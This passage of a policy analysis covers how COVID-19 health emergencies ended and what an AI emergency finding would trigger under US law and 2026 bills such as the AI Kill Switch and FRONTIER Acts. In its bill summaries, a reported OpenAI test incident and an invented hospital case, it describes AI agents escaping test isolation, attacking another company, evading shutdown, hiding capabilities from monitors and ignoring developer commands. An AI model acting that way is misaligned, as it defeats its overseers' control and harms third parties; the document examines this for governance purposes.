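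Another sign is that rules outlast the reason for them. In February 2023, HHS wrote that the extra hospital capacity created by many waivers was "no longer necessary," yet those waivers were to stay in force until May 11. CMS could end waivers while the PHE was still in effect, as it had done with several nursing-home waivers in 2022. American Action Forum had warned that the longer such flexibilities last, the harder they are to undo. By February 2023, only nine states still had their original COVID-19 emergencies in effect, according to Hodge.

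The third sign is that unrelated things stop on the same day. On May 11, 2023, free tests under private insurance, higher hospital payments and the border expulsions all ended, as did HHS's express power to make laboratories report every COVID-19 test result. HHS warned that some places might no longer be able to calculate the share of tests that were positive. If a county's laboratories report 50 positive results but not the 950 negative ones, officials can't calculate that 5 percent of tests were positive, and they can't tell whether the 50 positives reflect a growing outbreak or more testing. Ending the emergency therefore removed some of the data that officials would need to decide whether to declare another one.

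### Ways to change how emergencies end

A fixed end date suits a program that people have to budget for, such as the extra Medicaid money. Congress could have set one sooner. The House passed the Build Back Better bill, which would have let states restart Medicaid eligibility checks on April 1, 2022, even if the PHE continued, but by that March it had almost no chance in the Senate. Congress eventually let states start removing people from Medicaid on April 1, 2023. The main objection to fixed dates is that Congress can miss its own deadlines, as it did twice with telehealth. Another is that a date set early in an emergency would be a guess.

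**Phase-downs.** A program can shrink in steps, as the extra Medicaid money did, or continue for a set period after the emergency, as FDA's guidances did. This prevents a sudden loss, but it costs money and keeps some rules in force after they are needed. An extra 180 days of relaxed menu labeling does little harm, but the same period would be harder to justify for a waiver that relaxes safety checks in nursing homes. Agencies should set the length separately for each rule, based on how long it takes to change back and who bears the risk in the meantime.

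**Approval by Congress.** The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019, would end most new national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. It would amend the NEA, not section 319, but Congress could also require its approval for a PHE to continue, perhaps after six months or a year. Congress now has to pass a law to end a PHE that the Secretary wants to continue. With an approval requirement, either house could end it by not acting.

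Supporters of requiring congressional approval for renewals can reasonably argue that Congress should vote on a power that lasts for years. But a divided Congress might let a public health emergency lapse during a deadly outbreak, or demand something unrelated in exchange for renewing it. A single vote would also keep hospital waivers, insurance and border policy tied together, as they are now. Approval would work better if Congress voted on the most expensive powers separately.

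HHS could name in advance several measures, such as hospitalizations and deaths, that it will use to judge whether an emergency continues, and explain at each renewal what they show. Outsiders could then see when HHS renewed an emergency for other reasons. Strict thresholds would be risky because measures can become unreliable. Reported case counts, for example, were far too low by July 2022.

If each power had to be renewed separately, the Secretary would have to give a reason for continuing each one, and any power without a reason would end. Section 319 already works a little like this for direct hiring, which renewals don't extend. The objection is the workload. CMS issued more than 200 Medicare waivers, and reviewing 200 of them at each of thirteen renewals would have meant 2,600 decisions. Officials with that many decisions to make would probably approve most of them without much thought.

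HHS could make the work manageable by reviewing minor rules in groups once a year and costly or risky powers every 90 days. FDA's notice shows that an agency can sort dozens of rules into groups and give a short reason for each group. Of the five changes, this one deals most directly with the problem Becerra faced, because a Secretary could end the powers that the disease no longer justified and keep the others. It wouldn't work for programs that Congress had tied to the PHE by statute, so Congress would have to write a separate ending for each of those into the law.

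## What an AI emergency finding would trigger under current law and pending bills

No US statute provides for an AI emergency finding. If an AI system blacked out a city or helped someone spread a disease, officials would have to use laws that Congress wrote for foreign threats, cyberattacks, power failures and epidemics. Those laws would let them help the victims and, in some cases, punish foreigners who took part. None of them expressly lets an official order an American company to switch off a model.

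Several bills would create that power, but none was law as of December 4, 2026. Those introduced in the current Congress will expire when it ends in early January 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them.

### Existing declarations that could apply to AI

| Determination | Who makes it, and on what test | What it opens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEA declaration | The President; no definition of an emergency | Only the powers the President names | One year, renewable |
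| Sanctions emergency (International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA) | The President; an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad | Freezing or controlling property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest | As long as the NEA declaration behind it |
| Radio powers (Communications Act, section 706) | The President; war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency | Suspending radio rules, and closing or taking over stations | As long as the President sees fit |
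| Wire powers (same section) | The President; war or a threat of war | The same powers over wire networks | Up to six months after the war or threat ends |
| Grid security emergency (Federal Power Act, section 215A) | The President, in writing; an actual or imminent attack or solar storm that seriously harms the grid's reliability | Emergency orders from the Energy Secretary | 15 days per order; the President must reconfirm the need for each new period |
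| Significant cyber incident (Homeland Security Act) | The Homeland Security Secretary; an actual or imminent incident that existing resources probably can't handle | A coordinated federal response and a special fund | 120 days, renewable; the power itself expires in 2028 |
| PHE (Public Health Service Act, section 319) | The HHS Secretary; a loose test with no threshold | The downstream authorities tied to section 319 | 90 days, renewable |

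The President could declare a national emergency about AI at any time, but he would have to name the existing powers he would use, and few of them fit. President Biden came closest in August 2023, when he declared an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive military and surveillance technologies, including AI. That declaration let the Treasury Department restrict American investment in Chinese companies, but it gave nobody power over an AI model.

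IEEPA works best when foreigners are clearly involved. If foreign hackers stole a model and used it to attack banks, the President could freeze their assets. He might not need a new declaration, because President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad in 2015 and later Presidents renewed it. But if an American company's model escaped its controls on the company's own servers, the President would struggle to identify a foreign source for the threat.

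IEEPA also exempts information and informational materials, such as publications and films. In 2020, federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exemption. A developer whose chatbot mostly produces text could make a similar argument.

Under section 706, the President can close a radio station in a disaster of any kind, but can close a wire network only during a war or the threat of one. Most internet traffic between data centers travels over cables, so an AI accident in peacetime would give the President only the less useful power, the one over radio. It is also unclear whether a data center that runs AI models counts as a communications facility.

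An electronic attack on the grid can count as a grid security emergency only if it is a "malicious act," and the statute doesn't specify whose malice counts. If an AI agent damaged the grid while pursuing a badly specified goal, a utility could argue that nobody had acted maliciously. If the President found a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary could give orders to owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. The Secretary might be able to order power cut to the data center running the agent, but only to protect the grid.

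The definition of a significant cyber incident is easier to apply to AI because it depends on harm to information systems, not the attacker's motives. Declaring such an incident makes technical help and money available, and Congress has given the fund that pays for this $100 million. The declaration doesn't let anyone give the AI developer orders, and it wouldn't cover a model that helped someone make a toxin without affecting anyone else's computers.

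A PHE would fit that last case well. It would make the usual health powers available and, with a presidential declaration, allow section 1135 waivers for hospitals treating the victims, but the model could stay online throughout.

### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026, the federal government temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models using export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department can impose these controls without an emergency declaration.

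After the old export law lapsed in 2001, Presidents kept export controls in force through a national emergency until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The Act separated the controls from emergency declarations, so the Commerce Department can now use them at any time.

Export controls can apply inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there can count as an export. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by notifying it directly. A developer that can't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones might have to block all of them.

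Export controls have fewer procedural checks than the emergency powers above. A license requirement has no automatic end date, and the 2018 Act exempts most decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. The legal test concerns national security and foreign policy, which may have little to do with whether a model is safe for people in the United States to use. CMS's relief after the Change Healthcare cyberattack also came with fewer safeguards than an emergency power.

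The administration also influences releases less formally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads that group, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

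### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced this bill on July 23, 2026. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

The emergency power is separate from that duty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Homeland Security Secretary could give a company orders after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these would count as a covered incident:

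- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

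Only the incident involving deaths or damage requires harm. Read literally, the last item could cover a coding assistant that switched off a safety check to finish a task sooner. The Secretary could therefore easily make the determination, much as the HHS Secretary can under section 319. The main limit is on the action ordered, which must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident."

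The test is strict in requiring that the incident has already happened, so the Secretary couldn't act on test results showing that a model was likely to cause a disaster next week. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Representative Sara Jacobs complained in November that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Under the bill, a developer could argue that such a breakout was still part of a test. But the exclusion probably doesn't cover events outside the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its flaws) as testing in a controlled environment.

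The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model used only by a lab's own staff therefore seems to fall outside the emergency power, however dangerous it is. The department could change these definitions by rule.

The Secretary could order a company to stop running the system, cut off some or all users, or shut it down. A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department would then have to verify compliance and report to Congress, although the bill gives no deadline for the report.

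**Appeals and penalties.** A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. At that rate, the smallest company the bill covers could owe a full year's AI revenue after 25 days.

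The order has no end date, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to renew it or to lift it once the problem is fixed. By contrast, the opioid PHE, though renewed many times, expires after 90 days unless it is renewed again. If the Secretary shut down an AI system in March and the developer repaired it in June, both appeal deadlines would already have passed, and the company would depend on the Secretary to withdraw the order.

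The idea has some support from Republican leaders. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch bill. The FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This section describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised.

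Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

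- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

This test can be met before anyone has died, which makes it more useful than the Kill Switch bill's for preventing a disaster. But the bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending." A model that can already help make a weapon arguably presents a risk today, even if no one is likely to use it that way for years, and on that reading the word "imminent" barely narrows the test.

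Section 8 also covers more models. It applies to any developer, regardless of revenue, that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it covers development and internal use as well as released products. An order would normally extend to modified copies and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs.

**How an order would run.** If the risk leaves no time for a full finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too close. For an order served on March 1, the latest dates would be:

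| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 11 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| April 10 | The Secretary decides, after a hearing in which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days |
| July 13 | A final order issued on April 14 lapses after 90 days |

The Secretary would have to issue the final order while the provisional one was still in force, which in this example leaves only a few days after the hearing decision. If the Secretary never decided, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could follow. The Secretary could issue another provisional order only if the facts had materially changed. Under the Kill Switch bill, by contrast, the company stays shut down if the official does nothing.

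The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each. Each renewal would need a new written finding based on current facts. A renewal like the last one for COVID-19, which mainly gave time to wind down the emergency, would be much harder to defend in court.

Unlike the COVID-19 renewals, the order must also include criteria for lifting it. The Secretary must lift it when the developer meets those criteria or the risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days if the developer asks for it to be lifted.

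The bill is weaker on early access to a judge. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A company could lose its main product for six weeks before a judge examined the evidence. Under the Kill Switch bill, it could go to court on the first day. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

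The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Those evaluators would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would still decide whether to act.

Under the July text, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed by any other route.

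The clause would stop officials from using export controls or sanctions to avoid the hearing and the time limits. But whether it applies depends on the government's reasons. An export restriction meant to keep technology from a foreign army would probably remain lawful, so officials would have an incentive to describe a safety problem as a foreign policy one. The clause could also cause trouble in a real emergency. If the Energy Secretary cut power to a data center to save the grid, the developer could argue that the actual reason was catastrophic risk.

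It would also conflict with the Kill Switch bill. That bill doesn't mention section 8, so if Congress passed both as written, a developer could challenge many Homeland Security orders as unauthorized. Congress would have to add a cross-reference or choose one department.

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill still relies on outside evaluators and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have overridden some of them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged a related earlier draft harmful on balance because it would have done the same. Obernolte is still talking with Trahan but hasn't formally joined the new version. The new version may not keep the July time limits or the exclusive-route clause, so its text needs to be checked before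 relying on either.

### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. That largely removes the need for an emergency finding for new models, because the government could withhold approval. An emergency power would still matter for a model that passed review and later turned out to be dangerous.

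The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican). When they released an outline in November, Jacobs described "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

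The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Commerce's AI testing center could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, even when there is no emergency.

Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticize its timing. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. Starting with the emergency power makes sense if a disaster could come soon, but during those 18 months the Secretary might have to decide on emergency orders without most of the new testing system that would supply the evidence.

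Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. Politico published the draft on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

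Anthropic's leaked bill uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but lists fewer dangers. A model that helped someone make nerve gas would meet the FRONTIER test but might not meet Anthropic's. The government would also have to prove the risk to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is plausible, since the government blocked Anthropic's own models in June without meeting any such test. But the July FRONTIER Act would also have closed off other routes, so part of the objection applies to the bill Hashim prefers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contains "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since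 June.

Senate negotiators have worked on another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the bill would also override state AI laws. Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar still seemed far from a deal.

### The bills compared

The table describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues, Jacobs' office and Bot Mutiny don't cover that point.

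| Bill and status | Who finds | On what test | What follows automatically | What is optional | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act; introduced July 2026 | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | After an order: saved records, notice to users, an audit and a report to Congress | Any proportionate order to the company, up to a shutdown | No end date |
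| FRONTIER Act; introduced July 2026, since revised | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | After an order: coverage of modified and derived models, and notice to Congress within three days | Suspending or restricting all or part of a model's development or use | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| MONITOR Act; introduced December 2026 | A new Commerce regulator | Approval before release | No release without approval | Blocking dangerous models | — |
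| SAFE AI Act; discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger | — | Emergency halting orders | — |
| Anthropic's draft; not introduced | A court, at the government's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | — | Blocking release or use | — |

Under the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills, an AI emergency finding has an effect only if an official chooses to issue an order. The order then triggers the automatic effects.

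### Whether a finding would open other programs

Unlike a PHE, a finding under the Kill Switch bill or the July FRONTIER Act wouldn't open other agencies' programs. Neither bill connects its finding to disaster aid, health coverage, grid orders or any agency's emergency fund. No such link appears in the accounts of the other three proposals either.

Congress could add trigger clauses later, as it did with section 319. The FRONTIER Act would let another law authorize restrictions on a model if that law expressly referred to section 8. Laws that only provided money or relaxed rules for victims would not need that permission to refer to the Commerce Secretary's finding.

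Suppose the July FRONTIER Act were in force and an unsupervised AI agent disrupted pharmacy claims and power controls in two states. Officials would need several separate decisions:

1. The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and suspends the model.
2. The Homeland Security Secretary declares a significant cyber incident, which makes the response fund available.
3. The President determines in writing that a grid security emergency exists, so that the Energy Secretary can give orders to utilities.
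4. The HHS Secretary determines that a PHE exists, and the President makes a Stafford Act or NEA declaration, so that hospitals can get section 1135 waivers.

None of the first three would count toward the waivers. This separation protects against some of what happened with COVID-19, because lifting the order on the model couldn't end anyone's health coverage. But it also means that the official who first learns of the danger may have no duty to warn the others. Section 8 requires the Commerce Secretary to notify committees of Congress, but not HHS, the Energy Department or state governors.

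People who use the model could be unaware of an order too. The Kill Switch bill requires the developer to tell users about an order as far as practicable. Section 8 does not require this, and the only documents it requires the Secretary to publish are final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A hospital that relied on a suspended model to read scans could learn of the suspension only when the software stopped working.

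## Deciding what an AI emergency finding should trigger automatically

The bills introduced so far attach little to an AI emergency finding beyond orders to the developer, so Congress can still choose what a finding would trigger. Congress could make each consequence automatic, make it available only after a separate finding, or leave it out of the emergency law.

Published work on AI emergencies deals mostly with detecting them and stopping the system. Much less of it covers how to sort the other legal consequences, so the sorting procedure and placements here are a proposal, based mainly on the record of public health emergencies. The named sources support some parts of the proposal and dispute others.

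### Five tests for each consequence

Drafters should first describe the consequence narrowly enough to judge it, for example as "the Commerce Department may spend up to $50 million on technical help for 30 days" rather than "emergency funding."

They should then check whether the step needs to wait for an emergency finding. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 reported AI incidents. In 632 of them, nobody stopped the system because either the legal authority or the technology to do so was missing. Legal authority was usually the missing part, but in 30 of 35 cases involving highly autonomous systems, it was the technology. Half of those 30 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents, so this is weak evidence about agents. Still, an emergency finding can't create a missing off switch, so developers should have to maintain one at all times.

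For anything that does need an emergency, five tests help place it:

- **Delay.** Would people be harmed if an official took another day to decide?
- **Reversal.** Could officials undo the step if the finding turned out to be wrong? Some medical suppliers that enrolled under relaxed checks during COVID-19 could keep billing Medicare afterward.
- **Fit.** Would the step help in nearly every event that could justify the finding? The extra Medicaid money failed this test, because every state got the same increase whatever its needs.
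- **Cost.** Who pays, and could a mistake badly hurt people who had nothing to do with the emergency?
- **Ending.** Could the step stop on a set date without cutting off people who have come to rely on it?

A step should be automatic only if it passes all five tests. A step that would help in some AI emergencies but fails the delay, reversal or cost test should require a separate finding. Congress should leave out a step if it has little to do with the hazard, or if ending it would be so disruptive that officials would keep renewing the emergency instead. Congress could still enact such a step as an ordinary law.

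### Placing eleven candidates

| Possible consequence | Placement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | Automatic | It costs almost nothing and lets others check the finding |
| More frequent incident reports | Automatic, on top of a permanent reporting duty | Officials need new facts within hours |
| Preserving records | Automatic | Nobody can recover deleted logs |
| Emergency staff and contracts | Automatic, with limits | Every response needs experts, and short contracts expire |
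| A capped fund | Automatic | The cap limits the cost of a mistake |
| Relief from deadlines | Separate finding | Many AI emergencies wouldn't stop anyone from filing a report |
| Restricting or shutting down a model | Separate finding | A mistake could cut off millions of users |
| Limits on computing | Separate finding with a stricter test | Unrelated customers may share the same data center |
| Liability protection | Separate finding, only for those following an order | Injured people could permanently lose their claims |
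| Control of communications | Not attached | It rarely fits the hazard and is easy to misuse |
| Open-ended benefits for displaced workers | Not attached | Job losses don't start or end with the emergency |

Incident reporting has to begin before the finding, because officials need the reports to decide whether to make one. Some laws already require this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a European code that gives developers two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Kill Switch bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow 15 days, which is too long for an emergency.

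A finding could shorten the interval between updates, for example to 12 hours. The basic reporting duty would continue after the finding ended, which would avoid a loss of data like the one at the end of the COVID-19 public health emergency. But reports are useful only if someone can act on them. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, points out that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

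Preserving records is urgent because the emergency response can destroy them. Perez warns that cutting the power to an AI agent may corrupt the logs investigators need. Under the Kill Switch bill, the duty to save records starts only when the government issues an order, so useful logs could disappear while officials decide whether to issue one. The records may include users' private conversations, so the automatic duty to save them should cover only the affected system and expire after a fixed period.

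Emergency hiring is a weak substitute for having experts ready, because someone hired after the finding would probably arrive too late for the first decisions. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a permanent federal response unit, regular drills and a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency. An emergency fund also needs money in it before the emergency, and the Public Health Emergency Fund has lacked money for years.

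### The disputed placements

**Restricting or shutting down a model** is the hardest case. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) calls on governments to prepare emergency powers that activate automatically when predefined conditions occur, including temporary restrictions on operations. It also calls for judicial limits and strict transparency.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that the response should depend on the cause of the emergency. If AI systems interact in a harmful way that nobody intended, he favors automatic "circuit breakers" like those that halt stock trading during a crash. If an AI system is deliberately working against human control, he favors a series of stronger measures that officials authorize and verify as they go.

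That distinction makes sense, but officials may not know in the first hours which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher's framework also leaves out detection and verification, which an automatic shutdown depends on. A stock exchange can measure a price drop exactly, but no comparable number shows that a developer has lost control of a model.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government halt an AI system's development, secure its weights and bring experts together within 48 hours of detecting that the system is rapidly accelerating its own development. An official could make a separate finding within those 48 hours. Perez would require each emergency stop order to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. The main reason not to make a shutdown automatic is that someone has to make those judgments about the particular system. A company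 can still build automatic circuit breakers into its own products without waiting for the government.

**Limits on computing** could go further than an order to the developer. Perez proposes letting an agency order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt specified AI activity when serious harm is imminent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that AI systems confined to data centers are fairly simple to shut down, while one that has spread widely across personal computers would be much harder to stop. That is a reason to act early, but a data center may also run a bank's payments or a hospital's records. The official should therefore have to show that an order to the developer wouldn't work, and should cut off as few other customers as possible.

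**Liability protection** should cover a cloud company for obeying an order to disconnect a customer. Extending it to the developer whose model caused the harm would shift the cost to the injured people and weaken the developer's reason to prevent the next incident. Developers could reply that fear of lawsuits makes companies slow to report problems. The European code addresses that concern more narrowly by providing that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues explain. US health law already requires a separate declaration before makers of medical countermeasures get protection from lawsuits.

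**Relief from deadlines** is harder to decide. An agency can usually backdate it, so waiting a few days does limited damage. But hospitals in Hawaii spent weeks in 2026 not knowing which rules the government would later waive. Congress could give an automatic 14-day extension to any organization that officials list as affected, and require a separate finding for anything longer.

**Control of communications** might help in an extreme case. Gruetzemacher includes shutting down parts of the network among the measures for severe incidents, because an AI system may need the network to spread. But hospitals and emergency services need it too, and a President could misuse this power to silence critics. If Congress wants the power available for the worst cases, it should write a separate law with a much stricter test.

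**Benefits for displaced workers** have a strong case, but an unemployment measure would track the need for them more closely than an emergency finding would. Automation could eliminate many jobs without any emergency. An emergency about a runaway AI agent might last ten days, while a laid-off worker might need help for a year. If the benefits depended on the finding, officials would have a reason to keep renewing it after they had stopped the agent. People who lose work because the government shut down a model might deserve temporary help, but Congress should set the dates for that help separately.

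### Arguments for broad automatic effects

Speed is the best argument for automatic triggers. In 2020, states got extra Medicaid money quickly, but section 1135 waivers required two declarations, and the second came six weeks after the first. A similar delay could make an AI emergency response useless.

A second argument is that people can prepare if they know in advance what a finding will trigger. A hospital could keep staff trained to work without AI, and a developer could practice saving its logs. Automatic effects also leave less room for lobbying and political delay. A large developer could press officials to postpone each separate decision, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the harm from a crisis often depends on how fast governments respond.

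The record of public health emergencies supports these arguments mainly for the start of an emergency, because broad effects make the start easier to predict but the end harder. Tying Medicaid money to the PHE prevented lapses like those in telehealth, but states could not predict when the money would stop.

Wilkinson and colleagues also use COVID-19 as a warning about improvised responses. Their case study is about countries failing to cooperate, so it supports preparing in advance but is weak evidence about how many domestic powers one finding should trigger.

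### Arguments for narrow effects

A broad finding will often fit the event poorly, as CMS's original out-of-network rule for private Medicare plans did during COVID-19. AI emergencies could vary even more than health emergencies, because a stolen model, a chatbot that helps someone make a toxin and an agent that disrupts payments have little in common except the technology.

Officials may also hesitate to make a finding that automatically imposes large burdens. The evidence from public health is mixed. Secretaries often declare PHEs for storms and fires, so they don't seem reluctant when a declaration mostly helps people. HHS didn't declare one for the Change Healthcare cyberattack, but that alone doesn't show that the consequences of a declaration deterred the department. A finding that automatically shut down a popular AI product would be harder to make than one that helped hospitals after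 a storm, because the official would immediately face angry customers and a company able to challenge the finding in court.

The pressure to renew is much better documented, since the last COVID-19 renewal mainly gave states and agencies time to wind down. An AI finding could create the same pressure if hospitals, states or workers depended on it for money.

The remaining worry is that officials could misuse emergency powers, as in the attempt to cancel student debt under a national emergency. A separate finding wouldn't stop an official from stretching a power, but it would produce a specific reason that a court could examine.

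Separate findings can also become a formality. For example, a disaster declaration helps open Medicare waivers that the President may not have considered. Officials should therefore have to consider the particular power each finding would open. On the whole, experience with health emergencies favors a small automatic package that starts fast, with separate tests for the expensive or risky powers.

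### Where the health comparison fails

An AI emergency could move much faster than an epidemic. In July 2026, during an OpenAI security test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Officials may have hours to limit the harm but need days to find the cause, so a 90-day term suits neither task.

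An AI order would also apply to very few companies. A shutdown order might name one developer, whereas a PHE can relax rules for thousands of hospitals. Having so few recipients makes the order easier to deliver. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its Fable model in June 2026. Hospitals seldom need to challenge a PHE that relaxes rules for them, but a developer ordered to shut down a model will probably hold most of the evidence and may lose a large share of its revenue, so it needs a quick way to challenge the order.

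The third difference is that AI services cross borders. Fortune (2026) reported that the June order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's noncitizen employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't quickly verify nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that other governments were increasingly uneasy about Washington's control over models used around the world. A US order to an American developer might also have no effect on a stolen copy running on a foreign server.

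International health rules offer a partial model for what an AI emergency finding should trigger. Countries must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox, to the World Health Organization. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar immediate alerts for stolen model weights, AI help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of developer control. The US could automatically notify affected governments when it makes a finding. That would require few resources, though officials might need to withhold details that could help an attacker.

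These differences support shorter deadlines and faster review. They don't give a reason to attach more programs to the finding.

### An invented case: a hospital outage in three states

This case and its numbers are invented. At 4 a.m. on Tuesday, March 9, 2027, an AI agent that manages hospital beds and medication orders starts ignoring its developer's commands. It locks staff out of medication records at 40 hospitals in three states. Each hospital loses $1 million a day, for a total of $40 million a day.

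Another 900 hospitals use the same underlying model to read scans, and it is working normally there. Without it, each hospital would lose $50,000 a day, for a total of $45 million a day.

Officials make an AI emergency finding at 10 a.m. Once they stop the agent through the company that runs its servers, the 40 hospitals need 48 hours to restore their records. The developer needs until 10 a.m. on March 19 to repair the model and prove the repair works.

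Under a broad design, the finding immediately suspends the model everywhere. It also opens the fund, relaxes billing deadlines and protects companies from lawsuits, all for as long as the finding lasts. The agent stops at 10 a.m., and the hospitals recover at 10 a.m. on Thursday, 54 hours after the outage began:

2.25 days × $40 million = $90 million

The 900 other hospitals lose their scan reader for ten days:

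10 days × $45 million = $450 million

Under a design with separate findings, the 10 a.m. finding notifies Congress, makes the developer save its records, sends in experts and opens the fund. The Commerce Secretary takes another six hours to issue an order that cuts off the agent at the 40 hospitals but leaves the scan reader running. The outage therefore lasts 60 hours:

2.5 days × $40 million = $100 million

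| | One finding opens everything | Separate findings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops | 10 a.m. on March 9 | 4 p.m. on March 9 |
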